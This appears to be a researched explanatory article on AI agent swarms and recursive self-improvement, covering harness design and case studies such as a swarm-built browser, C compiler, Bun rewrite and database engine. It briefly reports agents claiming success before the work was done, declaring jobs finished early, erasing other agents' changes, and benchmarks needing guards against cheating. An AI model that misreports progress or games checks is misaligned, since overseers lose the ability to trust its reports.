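# AI agent swarms and recursive self-improvement: why improving software still takes human supervision

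## What would it mean for AI agents to improve software, or themselves, without people?

AI agents are language models that can open and change files, run programs and respond to the results. At some companies they now write most of the code. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work. It is an open question whether agents could do without that supervision, and whether they could improve the programs and models they are made of. The、latter idea dates back to the 1960s and is now called recursive self-improvement.

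### An agent, its harness and a swarm

The software developer Simon Willison collected rival definitions of "agent" for years before settling on this one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model.

Suppose a sports club keeps its membership list in a small program that can export the list to a spreadsheet, but the export leaves out everyone whose surname contains an apostrophe. The club's secretary asks an agent to fix it. The model receives the request and a description of the available tools, and first outputs a tool call to search the code for "export". A surrounding program runs the search and returns the result to the model. The next calls read a file, change two lines and run the program's tests, which are small automatic checks, such as whether a list of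 five members produces a file with five rows. One test fails. The error message goes back to the model, which changes another line and runs the tests again. They pass, and the agent reports that it has finished.

The surrounding program is the harness. It supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and checks, and *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) has the short formula "Agent = Model + Harness". Some researchers say "scaffold" instead. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time *t* as a pair,

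$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t),$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that it acquired in training, and Σ for the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. Editing a prompt is quick and easy to undo. Changing the parameters takes further training, which is slow and expensive.

A harness also reflects its builders' assumptions about the model. Engineers at Anthropic noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it neared the limit of the text it could take in at once, so they added resets to the harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that such assumptions become outdated as models improve. Some of an agent's apparent independence therefore comes from human work on the harness, and an outdated harness may make a model look weaker than it is.

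The harness can also continue a task after the model has stopped. *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) distinguishes the loop inside an agent, which ends when the model reports that it is done, from an outer loop in which the harness determines whether the task is finished. If it is not, the harness sends another message, opens a new session or passes the task to another machine.

A swarm is a group of AI agents, from about ten to thousands, working on one project at the same time. In the experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), each agent had its own virtual machine and could post to a forum shared by the whole swarm. One swarm of 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security holes. Other swarms, with 10 to 80 agents, each built a game in a shared code repository.

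### What "make it better" leaves unsaid

Anthropic compares Claude's work with the way its own employees progress. New employees get a specified task, such as repairing an export button. More experienced employees get a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and have to work out the method themselves. The most senior employees choose the goals, for example by deciding what the team should build next quarter.

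The club's program has work of each kind. Fixing the missing apostrophes is a specified task, because somebody has already found the fault and knows what a correct export looks like. If the program becomes very slow on the evening registration opens, the club can give an agent the goal of speeding it up and let it choose the method. The agent then has to form guesses, test them and design a fix, but the club has already decided what matters. An agent that also chose the goal would have to work out what the club needs from its program next, if anything.

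In June 2026, Anthropic judged that people still supply Claude with the goal but no longer have to supply the method. An experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which Fortune (2026) described in March, is consistent with this. Karpathy had an agent work on improving the training of a small language model. Over two days, it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened the training time. The same changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Karpathy gave the agent a target that could be measured with a clock, but nobody told it what to try.

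The instruction "make it better" includes no measure of improvement and no point at which the program is good enough to leave alone. The treasurer would like automatic payment reminders, but some members would hate them. An agent could double the speed of an export that already takes one second. It could remove an odd-looking column that the accountant needs every January, or rewrite the whole program, perhaps very well, in a newer language. The existing tests might pass after any of these changes. Anthropic makes the same point with the request "buy me new shoes," which has unstated limits on size, budget and time that an agent may miss if it takes the words literally.

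Models do respond to such vague requests, and Willison (2025) explained why in a January blog note. The model receives "write better code" together with the conversation so far, so the request amounts to showing it some code and asking for suggestions. Willison had done the same with a guacamole recipe, repeating "make it tastier" several times, and got "bizarre and fun variations". Producing variations is easy, but knowing which ones the club would want to keep is hard and takes two abilities.

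Scope judgement is deciding which changes are worth making, how large they should be and when to stop. Quality judgement is deciding whether finished work is good by standards that the available tests do not capture. An agent that rewrites a program in a new language when the program already works well has failed at scope, even if the rewrite is flawless. An agent that fixes the apostrophe bug by copying the export code into a second, nearly identical file has picked the right job but done it badly. Anthropic says "good code" can mean code that works or code that another engineer can understand and build on. Tests are much better at checking the first than the second.

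Some jobs have an oracle, an outside check that reliably shows whether work is correct. Examples include a proof checker and a reference compiler, a trusted program for translating code whose results an agent can compare with those of its own compiler. An agent with an oracle needs little judgement about correctness, but the oracle doesn't show whether the job was worth doing. To measure an agent rather than guide it, researchers use a held-out test, which the agent can't see or optimise against.

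In research, the corresponding skill is called research taste. Anthropic uses the term for the ability to pick problems worth solving, tell sound results from doubtful ones, and notice when a line of work is going nowhere. It considers people better at this than AI for now.

### Supervision before, during and after a run

Supervision covers any choice people make, at any stage, about goals, tests, corrections or whether to accept the result. Before the run, the club's secretary chooses the export fault as the thing to fix, and somebody writes the tests. During the run, the secretary may see that the agent is about to restructure the whole database and tell it not to. Afterwards, the secretary opens the spreadsheet, looks for the O'Briens, and accepts the change or sends it back.

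When people describe agents as working "without supervision", they often mean only that nobody corrected them during the run. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) uses the phrase "minimal supervision" for a project whose task the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had set in advance. Similarly, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that agents had designed every experiment in an AI safety study, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

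People can also correct agents between attempts. OpenAI describes a routine in which an engineer gives a task to Codex, its coding agent. Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents for reviews and revises until all the agent reviewers approve. When something failed, the engineers usually worked out which capability was missing and built it before the next attempt, rather than telling Codex to try harder. In the outer loops that Ronacher describes, another model can also decide whether to accept the work once the agent reports that it is done. Ronacher compares the person's remaining role to a messenger's.

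A person still has to start the run. If typing "make this better" counts as supervision, no agent could ever work unsupervised, and the claim that swarms need people would be true by definition. A fair trial gives the agents that instruction and no other human help, such as hints about what is wrong, tests written for the trial, or corrections. People may score the result, provided they do not repair it.

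### From proofs to test scores

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined machines improving without any human involvement. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes his definition of an ultraintelligent machine as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Good offered no method for building one, but because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

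In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could rewrite some of its own methods. It stored its rules of thumb for solving problems as code, which it could modify and test. Ren and colleagues note that EURISKO's practical success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and weeded out unproductive rules.

Two decades later the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed to replace that person with mathematical proof. The machine starts with some ordinary problem-solving program, a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its environment, and a utility function. A typical one is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

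$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \,\middle|\, s, Env\right]$$

Here *s* is the machine's present state, *Env* is the present state of its environment, *r*(τ) is the reward at time τ, and *T* is the end of the machine's life. *E* is an average over the futures that the probability distribution μ allows. One part of the machine, the proof searcher, looks for a possible rewrite of the code and a proof that making this rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code as it is includes the option of continuing to search and finding something better later, so a rewrite that passes is the best available relative to the axioms and resources.

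The Gödel machine must ignore any change that it cannot prove is an improvement, however useful the change might be. This would rule out almost every interesting change to the club's program, since no axioms describe what the members will like. A person also has to set the machine's purpose by writing the utility function into the axioms at the start.

Present systems no longer require proof that a change to themselves will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) says that such proof is impossible in practice for most changes. Its agent edits its own harness and tests each change on a coding benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a score). This makes self-modification feasible with ordinary language models, but what counts as an improvement then depends on the benchmark, which people choose. A score can also rise without the improvement the benchmark's designers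 intended.

### Better software, a better harness or a better model

An agent that improves the club's program does not change itself. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, θ and Σ both stay the same. If the agent rewrites its own prompts or tools, Σ changes but θ does not. Training a successor produces a new θ, which requires data, experiments, a lot of computing power and a way to tell whether the new model is better.

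| What improves | What changes in the agent | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Some other software | Nothing | The export includes every member |
| The agent's own harness | Prompts, memory, tools or control logic (Σ) | The agent gives itself a better tool for searching code |
| The model | Parameters (θ) | A new model writes and judges code better than the old one |

Changes to the harness or the model are bounded self-improvement as long as the system alters only part of itself and people decide how success is measured. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), the improvements must also make the system better at producing the next ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey by Wu and colleagues, stresses that repeated optimisation alone does not meet this condition. An agent could speed up the export a thousand times without getting any better at finding the next speedup.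 The survey finds that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that nobody has yet demonstrated unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

Full recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the most autonomous form, in which an AI system designs, trains and tests a more capable successor without human involvement. Usage varies, and Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement", without "full", for this case. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, from October 2026, describes a scale by researchers in China that runs from Level 1, where people lead most of the development, to Level 5. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the systems of late 2025 as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

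An agent's harness is itself software, so an agent that cannot tell whether it has improved the club's program has the same difficulty with its own code, unless some score can stand in for that judgement. According to a technical paper Salvaggio cites, every improvement loop rests on the claim that some signal can replace human judgement.

### The claim in a strong and a weak form

It is a common view that agents still need people for such judgements. Deni Béchard writes in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* that AI systems still rely on people to set goals, design experiments and decide which changes count as progress. The article treats tests from November 2025 as recent. Other writers hold stronger or weaker versions of this view.

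The strong form of the claim is that present swarms cannot improve a program at all if they are told to "make this better" and left alone. Salvaggio is close to this view, and quotes researchers who concluded that agents cannot work their way, by small measured steps, to choosing good hypotheses or recognizing that an approach has failed. A single success on an ordinary program, with no hidden help, would refute the strong form for software.

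The weak form of the claim is that swarms cannot do this reliably. Some runs end well, but the program's owner cannot count on that without checking. Ronacher comes close to this position. In June 2026 he reported that loops with little human attention work astonishingly well for translating code between languages, exploring performance and scanning for security holes, but produce needless complexity and duplication in code that has to last. Refuting the weak form would take more than a single success. It would take many runs on varied programs, with a count of those that left the program worse as well as those that improved it. The acceptable failure rate depends on the owner. A sports club can restore yesterday's copy of its membership list, but a hospital may not be able to do the same with its patient records.

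Either form of the claim is about present systems, which change quickly. Anthropic raises the possibility that AI systems will fail at research taste for a time and then become good at it, as they have with other capabilities. A failure by an early 2025 model is therefore weak evidence about late 2026 models.

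## What have agent swarms built on their own, and what did people supply?

In 2026, swarms of agents built a web browser, a C compiler and a database engine, and solved a mathematical problem that had been open for about 90 years. One explanation, which fits some of these projects better than others, is that people had already set the goal and the agents had an oracle to check their work against. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, repeats his prediction that somebody would soon build a whole browser with AI, because ready-made test suites are a "cheat code".

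| Project | What the agents produced | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser, January 2026 | Over a million lines of code that can display many web pages | Web standards, reference screenshots, new instructions between runs |
| Anthropic's C compiler, February 2026 | 100,000 lines that can compile Linux | Tests, an existing compiler for comparison, special roles |
| Rewrite of Bun, mid-2026 | Over a million lines, now in everyday use | The old program, its tests, working rules |
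| Cursor's database engine, July 2026 | A working engine in a few thousand lines | An 835-page manual |
| The game *Fusepoint*, September 2026 | A playable shooting game | A detailed description of the game, tools for making it |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026 | A computer-checked proof | The question, choice of priorities, hints drawn from other agents' work |

### Dividing up a browser

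Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI agents. In November 2025, one of its engineers, Wilson Lin, began a side project to find out how much of a browser the newest models could write. He said in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), that he chose a browser because browsers are extremely complex, but published standards describe what they should do, and anyone can look at a page and see whether it displays correctly. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.5 did not get far. Lin recalls in *Towards self-driving codebases* that it wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of its plan and kept reporting success long before the browser was finished.

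*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes Lin's trial of a group of agents of equal rank. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, then claimed a task and updated the file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two agents could claim the same task, but agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Lin then replaced the locks with a simpler rule, under which a change failed if the file had altered since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but no agent was responsible for the browser as a whole, so they all avoided the hard parts and made small, safe changes, and the project made no progress for long periods.

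The system Lin presented in January 2026 ran mainly on GPT-5.2 and gave its agents different jobs. A planner read the code and wrote tasks. If an area, such as the code for page styles, was large enough to need its own plan, the planner started a sub-planner for it. Each worker took one task, finished it and added the result to the shared code without talking to the other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started afresh so that the agents didn't drift away from the goal.

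Lin reached a stable design only after several more attempts. In one version, every agent had to wait for the slowest worker. In another, a single agent had so many duties that it paused at random, refused to hand out enough work and declared the job finished too early. The final design had no judge, because the agents followed instructions to completion reasonably well without one. Lin also removed the integrator, an agent that checked and merged all changes, because hundreds of workers were queueing behind it. With each finished task, workers sent their planner a note that included any doubts or surprises, and the planner took these into account in the next tasks.

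Merging the agents' work still required a compromise. When Lin required every commit (a saved change to the shared code) to be free of errors, one typo could stop the whole system, and many agents would try to fix it at once and get in each other's way. He then let small errors through, since another agent would usually fix them soon. At its peak, the system ran about 2,000 agents and made around 1,000 commits an hour.

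Lin could stop a run once it had started, but he couldn't steer it. Between runs, he read the logs and rewrote the instructions. When he instructed the agents to implement the web standards, they spent their time on features that hardly any page uses. They neglected speed until he asked for it explicitly and enforced time limits. An early version had a structure that could never have grown into a full browser, and Lin blamed his own specification. He had also asked for a browser built from scratch but hadn't listed which libraries were off limits, and the agents brought in existing ones for page layout and for JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive. He wrote of the research that "taste, judgement, and direction came from humans".

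By late January the browser could load Wikipedia, CNN and GitHub, though somewhat slowly. JavaScript did not work, because an agent had switched off the unfinished engine while others were still building it. Outsiders disagreed about how impressive this was. On 16 January, two days after Cursor's announcement, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly. At its peak rate, the swarm would have made 100 commits in about six minutes, and Lin had deliberately accepted temporary errors, so the failures don't prove that the browser had never worked. But Lin also thought that such a system needs a final clean-up before release, and Cursor had published the code without a version that other people could run. Cursor soon added instructions, and on 19 January Willison got the browser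 working. Google's home page was legible, but its buttons were badly styled and a huge plus sign floated near one of them.

The code itself fared worse. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rates it at 1.3 stars out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the company sees. It estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a four-star program. The company sells tools for measuring code quality, so it has an interest in finding bad code, but Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, had a similar impression. In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, he called the browser "definitely not a good browser engine, objectively", and said that two rival engines did much more with much less code. Cursor had never meant it for everyday use. In Goldman's *Cursor used a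 swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026), the Cursor engineer Jonas Nelle said he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

The critic embedding-shapes then built a browser too, by directing one agent. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that this took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million for Cursor's browser, and that the result displayed ordinary pages without any third-party libraries. Cursor's browser was more ambitious, and its main purpose was to test whether thousands of agents could work together, but most of its code was evidently not needed to display a basic page.

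The browser only partly fits the explanation about oracles. The agents could compare pages with reference screenshots, and the compiler for Rust, the programming language they used, rejects many kinds of mistakes. These checks helped the agents get pages to look right and code to run, but they didn't measure whether another engineer could work with the code, which is where the browser did worst.

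### A compiler checked against another compiler

Nicholas Carlini's 16 agents at Anthropic had no planner. Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that each agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 in an endless loop, with instructions to break the problem into small pieces, work out what to do next and keep going until the compiler was perfect. An agent claimed a task by putting a small text file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same one, Git, the program that managed the shared code, made the second agent pick something else.

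This resembles the arrangement of equals that had failed at Cursor. It probably worked here because the compiler came with test suites, and as long as many separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get it to compile a different open-source program.

Then the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was one enormous task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so having 16 agents was no better than having one.

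Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a trusted reference. His new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the test program could return some of the files to GCC and try again, which narrowed the search. Suppose the fault could be in any of 40 files. If GCC compiles 20 of them and the kernel now works, the fault is probably among those 20, and a few more rounds will find it. Each agent had a different selection of files, so they were now fixing different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs required another technique.

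Most of Carlini's effort went into this kind of work. He wrote that the check on the agents' work must be "nearly perfect", or they would solve the wrong problem. He found good test suites, wrote scripts for building open-source programs, watched for mistakes the agents kept making, and designed tests to catch them. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes. Left alone, the agents would spend hours running tests, so he gave them a quick option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests. He also gave some agents special roles. One merged duplicate code, two worked on speed, another wrote documentation, and another criticised the design as an experienced Rust programmer might. The agents chose their own next tasks, but Carlini had decided that duplication and speed deserved attention.

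The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000 without counting Carlini's time, and produced about 100,000 lines of code. The model generated 140 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 1,400 for every line of finished code. A line of code is rarely more than a few dozen tokens long, so nearly all of the output was something other than the final code, such as reasoning, tool calls and code that the agents later replaced.

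The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processors, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom. It also has serious defects:

- For one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, the agents' code came to more than 60 kilobytes, where Linux allows 32. The compiler hands this stage to GCC.
- The agents' own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's versions for his demonstration.
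- Programs that it compiles run less efficiently than those from GCC with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.
- Carlini considered the Rust code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write.

Carlini tried hard to get the agents to fix several of these problems, but he only partly succeeded because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. Having a way to check for correct output was not enough to make the compiler good in other respects. His earlier trials also show how fast the models were changing. Opus 4.5, the previous version, could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

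OpenAI's swarm had a stricter check on its work. In September 2026 about 10,000 agents, running an unreleased model, worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. After 88 hours they had a proof that a fluid starting at rest under a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Quanta Magazine reported that this gave mathematicians confidence in the result. People still did a lot to direct the search. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to disprove it. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved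 agents over from other problems and showed them that solution. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and shared them with other groups, including the one that found the proof. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

### Swarms that work on existing software

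When a swarm works on a program people already use, it can easily make changes they dislike. But it has one big advantage over building from nothing, because the old version shows what the new one should do.

Lin's January post describes how agents replaced Solid, a toolkit for building user interfaces, with another called React in Cursor's own editor. The work took more than three weeks, added about 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The new code passed Cursor's automatic checks, but Lin wrote that it "still needs careful review". For example, a reviewer would have to try the menus in cases the checks didn't cover.

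In a smaller experiment in the same post, a long-running agent made video rendering in an unreleased Cursor product 25 times faster and added smooth zooming and panning. Cursor merged the code and planned to release it soon. This is some evidence that agents can improve software beyond a single measured target. But Lin's post doesn't include the agent's instructions, so someone may have asked for the zooming.

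The strongest example is Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to move much of it from the language Zig to Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. At first, agents ran Git commands that set aside or erased changes others were still making, according to his account quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Sumner banned those commands and any slow ones, and split the work among four copies of the code with 16 agents on each. The agents then got through 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days.

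The rewrite took 11 days and produced more than a million lines. At Anthropic's public prices it would have cost about $165,000, or less than 17 cents a line, which is close to the cost per line of Carlini's compiler. Anthropic has used the new Bun inside Claude Code, its coding agent, since June 2026. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner's report that it started 10% faster on Linux and that "otherwise, barely anyone noticed", which is a very good result for a rewrite of a program in daily use.

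Bun is therefore evidence against any claim that swarms produce only demonstrations, but it fits the explanation about oracles very well. Bun had a test suite with a million separate checks that worked for either language, and Sumner had other agents look for faults in the new code. When something went wrong, he changed the process that had generated the code instead of repairing the code by hand. He had also made the main decision about scope before the agents began, which was to keep what Bun did the same and change only the language.

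Speed is another goal that a computer can measure. Later in 2026, engineers from Cursor and the chip maker NVIDIA gave a swarm 235 problems involving GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out an AI model's arithmetic on graphics chips. Lin, Modi and colleagues report in *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* that after three weeks the average speedup was 38% over code that a single agent had already optimised. People supplied one file with the rules, tests and required format, and a benchmark. To guard against cheating, the benchmark rejected any result faster than the chip could physically run. A planner moved workers between problems as the measurements came in. The swarm beat the earlier code on 149 problems, more than doubling the speed on 45 of them, but made no gain on the other 86, although the goal was just as clear.

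Human advice doesn't always help with such tasks. A team from the University of Washington entered a contest for GPU kernels at MLSys 2026, a conference on computer systems for machine learning. For some entries the agents worked alone and chose their own strategy, while for others people helped, mostly with a single sentence about what to look at next. SyFI (2026), the team's own report, says that in one category the autonomous entry came first and the assisted one second. This is only one contest, and the team had still provided the tools and set the order of the main stages.

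### Success without an oracle

In July 2026, Cursor again tried building software from scratch, asking an improved swarm to write a Rust database engine compatible with the widely used SQLite. The agents had the 835-page SQLite manual but no access to the original program, its code, its tests or the internet. Cursor tested their work on millions of held-out database queries with known answers. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that every configuration of the new system eventually scored 100%.

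This is the clearest evidence against a simple version of the explanation. The agents had to judge for themselves whether their engine was correct, and they did it well enough to answer every test query correctly. But they had an unusually complete description of correct behavior, and the models had probably seen SQLite's public code in training, even though they couldn't look it up. The queries also tested only the answers, and a database that answers every query correctly can still be slow or lose its data in a power cut.

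Some of the credit belongs to people's work on the harness. Cursor's older swarm used the same manual, and after four hours its runs had scored between 11% and 77%, while the new system's runs had scored between 73% and 85%. The older swarm kept running into merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same code in incompatible ways. With Grok 4.5 it had more than 70,000, and Cursor had to pause the run. Sometimes two planners unknowingly duplicated each other's work, and one run ended up with three separate packages for handling database queries.

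Cursor's engineers dealt with this by having agents record important decisions in shared design documents and link the code to them. When two changes conflicted, a neutral third agent resolved the conflict. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in the same comparison. Its programs were also much shorter. With Fable 5 as the planner, the old system wrote 64,305 lines for the engine and the new one wrote 9,908. Cost per line is therefore a poor measure of a swarm's value, because the better system wrote fewer lines.

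The choice of models affected the cost more than the score. Using Opus 4.8 as planner and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, as worker cost $1,339. Using GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565 for the same job.

A much smaller project shows what can go wrong when agents write all of their own tests. In February 2026 kiankyars (2026) had agents based on Claude, Codex and Gemini write an engine like SQLite, and called the result a "simulacrum" rather than a production database. It passed 282 tests, all written by the AI. According to *Building SQLite with a small swarm*, its creator was sure it would fail the official tests and so saw no point in running them. A reader then noticed that when the engine joined a missing value to the word "hello", it returned "NULLhello", whereas SQLite treats the whole result as missing. An agent that misunderstands a rule may well write a test with the same misunderstanding,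 which the faulty code will then pass. Cursor's swarm avoided such errors in the queries that Cursor used, but it had both newer models and a carefully reworked harness, so comparing the two projects doesn't show which of these made the difference.

One way to reduce the problem is to separate building from testing. *Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses three agents that take turns, too few to count as a swarm. The planner chooses a small set of related tasks, which must include both repairs and something new, because an agent that only makes repairs can keep fixing details forever without finishing the program. Only the developer may change the code, and it tests the code as it works. The tester then receives a frozen copy that it can run and read but not edit, so it can't quietly fix a fault it should report. A feature counts as working only if the tester has evidence,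 such as a recording or a log, and everything else goes back to the planner as unfinished.

With GPT-5.6-Sol in all three roles, the system spent several days and 70 rounds on *Fusepoint*, a shooting game about defusing a bomb. During the run, people only restored network connections. Beforehand, they had supplied tools for making and testing games and a description that fixed much of the design, including a five-minute mission, two control points to capture and exactly 18 enemies. The agents recorded 81 problems, had to reopen 17 of them because later changes broke something that had worked, and had closed 65 by the end.

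The tester, which decided when a problem was closed, was the same model as the developer with different instructions and permissions. The paper also describes a questionnaire for human players, but the count of 65 measures the system's progress by its own standards, and a fault that the tester didn't recognise would never have entered the list.

Yan and colleagues also ran the method on 45 shorter game projects from a benchmark, which scored the results by criteria that the agents never saw. A single agent with GPT-5.5 averaged 49.6 points out of 100 on its first attempt. Three rounds of planning, building and testing raised this to 71.5. When the planner didn't receive the tester's reports, the score was only 65.2, so the reports were useful even without an oracle to confirm them.

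For comparison, the researchers let the single agent carry on without a separate planner or tester. They told it only to "Continue developing and testing the current game", which is about as vague as "make it better", although it still had the original description of each game. After two such requests, the average score had risen from 49.6 to 58.2. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim, at least for unfinished programs with a written description. It fits the weak form, because the improvement wasn't dependable. Forty of the 45 games ended with higher scores, but five ended with lower ones, including *Arcane Academy*, which fell from 59.3 to 52.1. Each game was run only once, so some of these changes may be chance. But a developer without the benchmark's scores would have had to play all 45 games to find the ones that had got worse.

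## What happens when a swarm must set its own standard of quality?

The swarms that wrote a browser, a compiler and a database engine could all compare their work with something, even if it was only a manual. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, each swarm had to create a text-based fantasy game for the web, with an open world to explore, but had no guide to what a good one would be like.

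### A fantasy game without a specification

Each swarm had between 10 and 80 agents and worked for 12 hours. Anthropic ran the test with five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5) and tried three prompts:

- The baseline prompt told the agents to form teams and work with each other.
- Another prompt specified which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing.
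- A "CEO" prompt put one agent in charge and told the others to take assignments from it.

The choice of prompt made little difference, and the games were bad in every case. They didn't run at human speed, their interfaces were baffling, and they were very hard to learn. Anthropic wrote that models "have poor taste in this arena and currently require significant human direction."

These faults are obvious to a person, who would notice within minutes that a game runs at the wrong speed. An agent may not notice, because it plays by sending a command and reading the text that comes back. A language model can also read a crowded screen without much trouble. The play testers in the second prompt were agents too, so they probably missed the same faults as the programmers.

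The verdict is Anthropic's own informal judgment. Anthropic published no scores for the games or ratings from outside players. It also didn't report what a single agent or a team of people would have made in the same 12 hours, so the test can't show that a swarm does worse than one agent. The shooting game *Fusepoint* was playable, but the agents that built it had a detailed description, a newer model and a different harness.

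The models differed greatly in how well their agents coordinated, but none produced a good game. If poor coordination had been the main obstacle, the swarms that coordinated best should have made noticeably better games.

### Merging code without working together

Agents in these swarms proposed each change as a pull request, which another agent could merge into the shared code. Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that the agents merged by the end.

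The two oldest models merged a much smaller share of their pull requests as their swarms grew from 10 agents to 80. In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but the agents merged few of them. Agents working on the same files often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Swarms of the three newer models merged most of their pull requests, even with 80 agents.

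This looks like better teamwork, but Anthropic also measured code sharing, which is how much an agent works on files that other agents have written. Let $w_{if}$ be the proportion of file *f* that agent *i* wrote. The rest of the file, $1 - w_{if}$, is other agents' work. The agent's score is the average of that remainder over all files, with more weight on files to which the agent contributed a larger proportion:

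$$S_i = \frac{\sum_f w_{if}\,(1 - w_{if})}{\sum_f w_{if}}$$

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.18. An agent that wrote 10% of each of five files scores 0.9. An agent that works only on files with no one else's code scores 0. Anthropic used the median agent's score for each swarm.

The median agent in both the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview swarms wrote nearly all the code in its own files. These agents avoided conflicts by hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merged share and relatively high code sharing, and its games were also poor.

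It is reasonable for each agent to keep to its own files, and human programmers often divide projects the same way. But a player experiences the whole game at once. The map, fighting and menus can each be reasonable but confusing together, and an agent that only looks after the menus has little reason to notice. The CEO prompt put one agent in charge of the whole game, but that didn't fix the games.

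A merged change may not even work. Suppose one agent changes the sports club's program to store birthdays with the month first, while another adds a file that sends birthday greetings and reads the day first. The changes touch different files, so they merge without conflict, but the greetings go out on the wrong dates. *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, a 2026 benchmark, looks for such failures by running hidden tests on agents' changes after a clean merge.

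*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much two agents lose by working separately. The researchers assembled 155 pairs of requests to change existing programs. In 70 pairs, the two changes had to fit together, for example because one part of the program would use data from the other. In the other 85, the requests called for conflicting changes to the same code, but a programmer who knew about both could satisfy them with one solution.

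A single Opus 4.8 agent given both requests in a pair succeeded on 86% of the pairs that had to fit together and 62% of the pairs that conflicted. When two agents worked at the same time, each on one request and unaware of the other agent, the rates fell to 57% and 16%. Each agent usually passed the tests for its own request. Telling the agents about each other didn't help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a little of the loss and used more tokens. The agents mostly wrote about the right things, but some read their messages too late or not at all, and others agreed on a design and then built something else.

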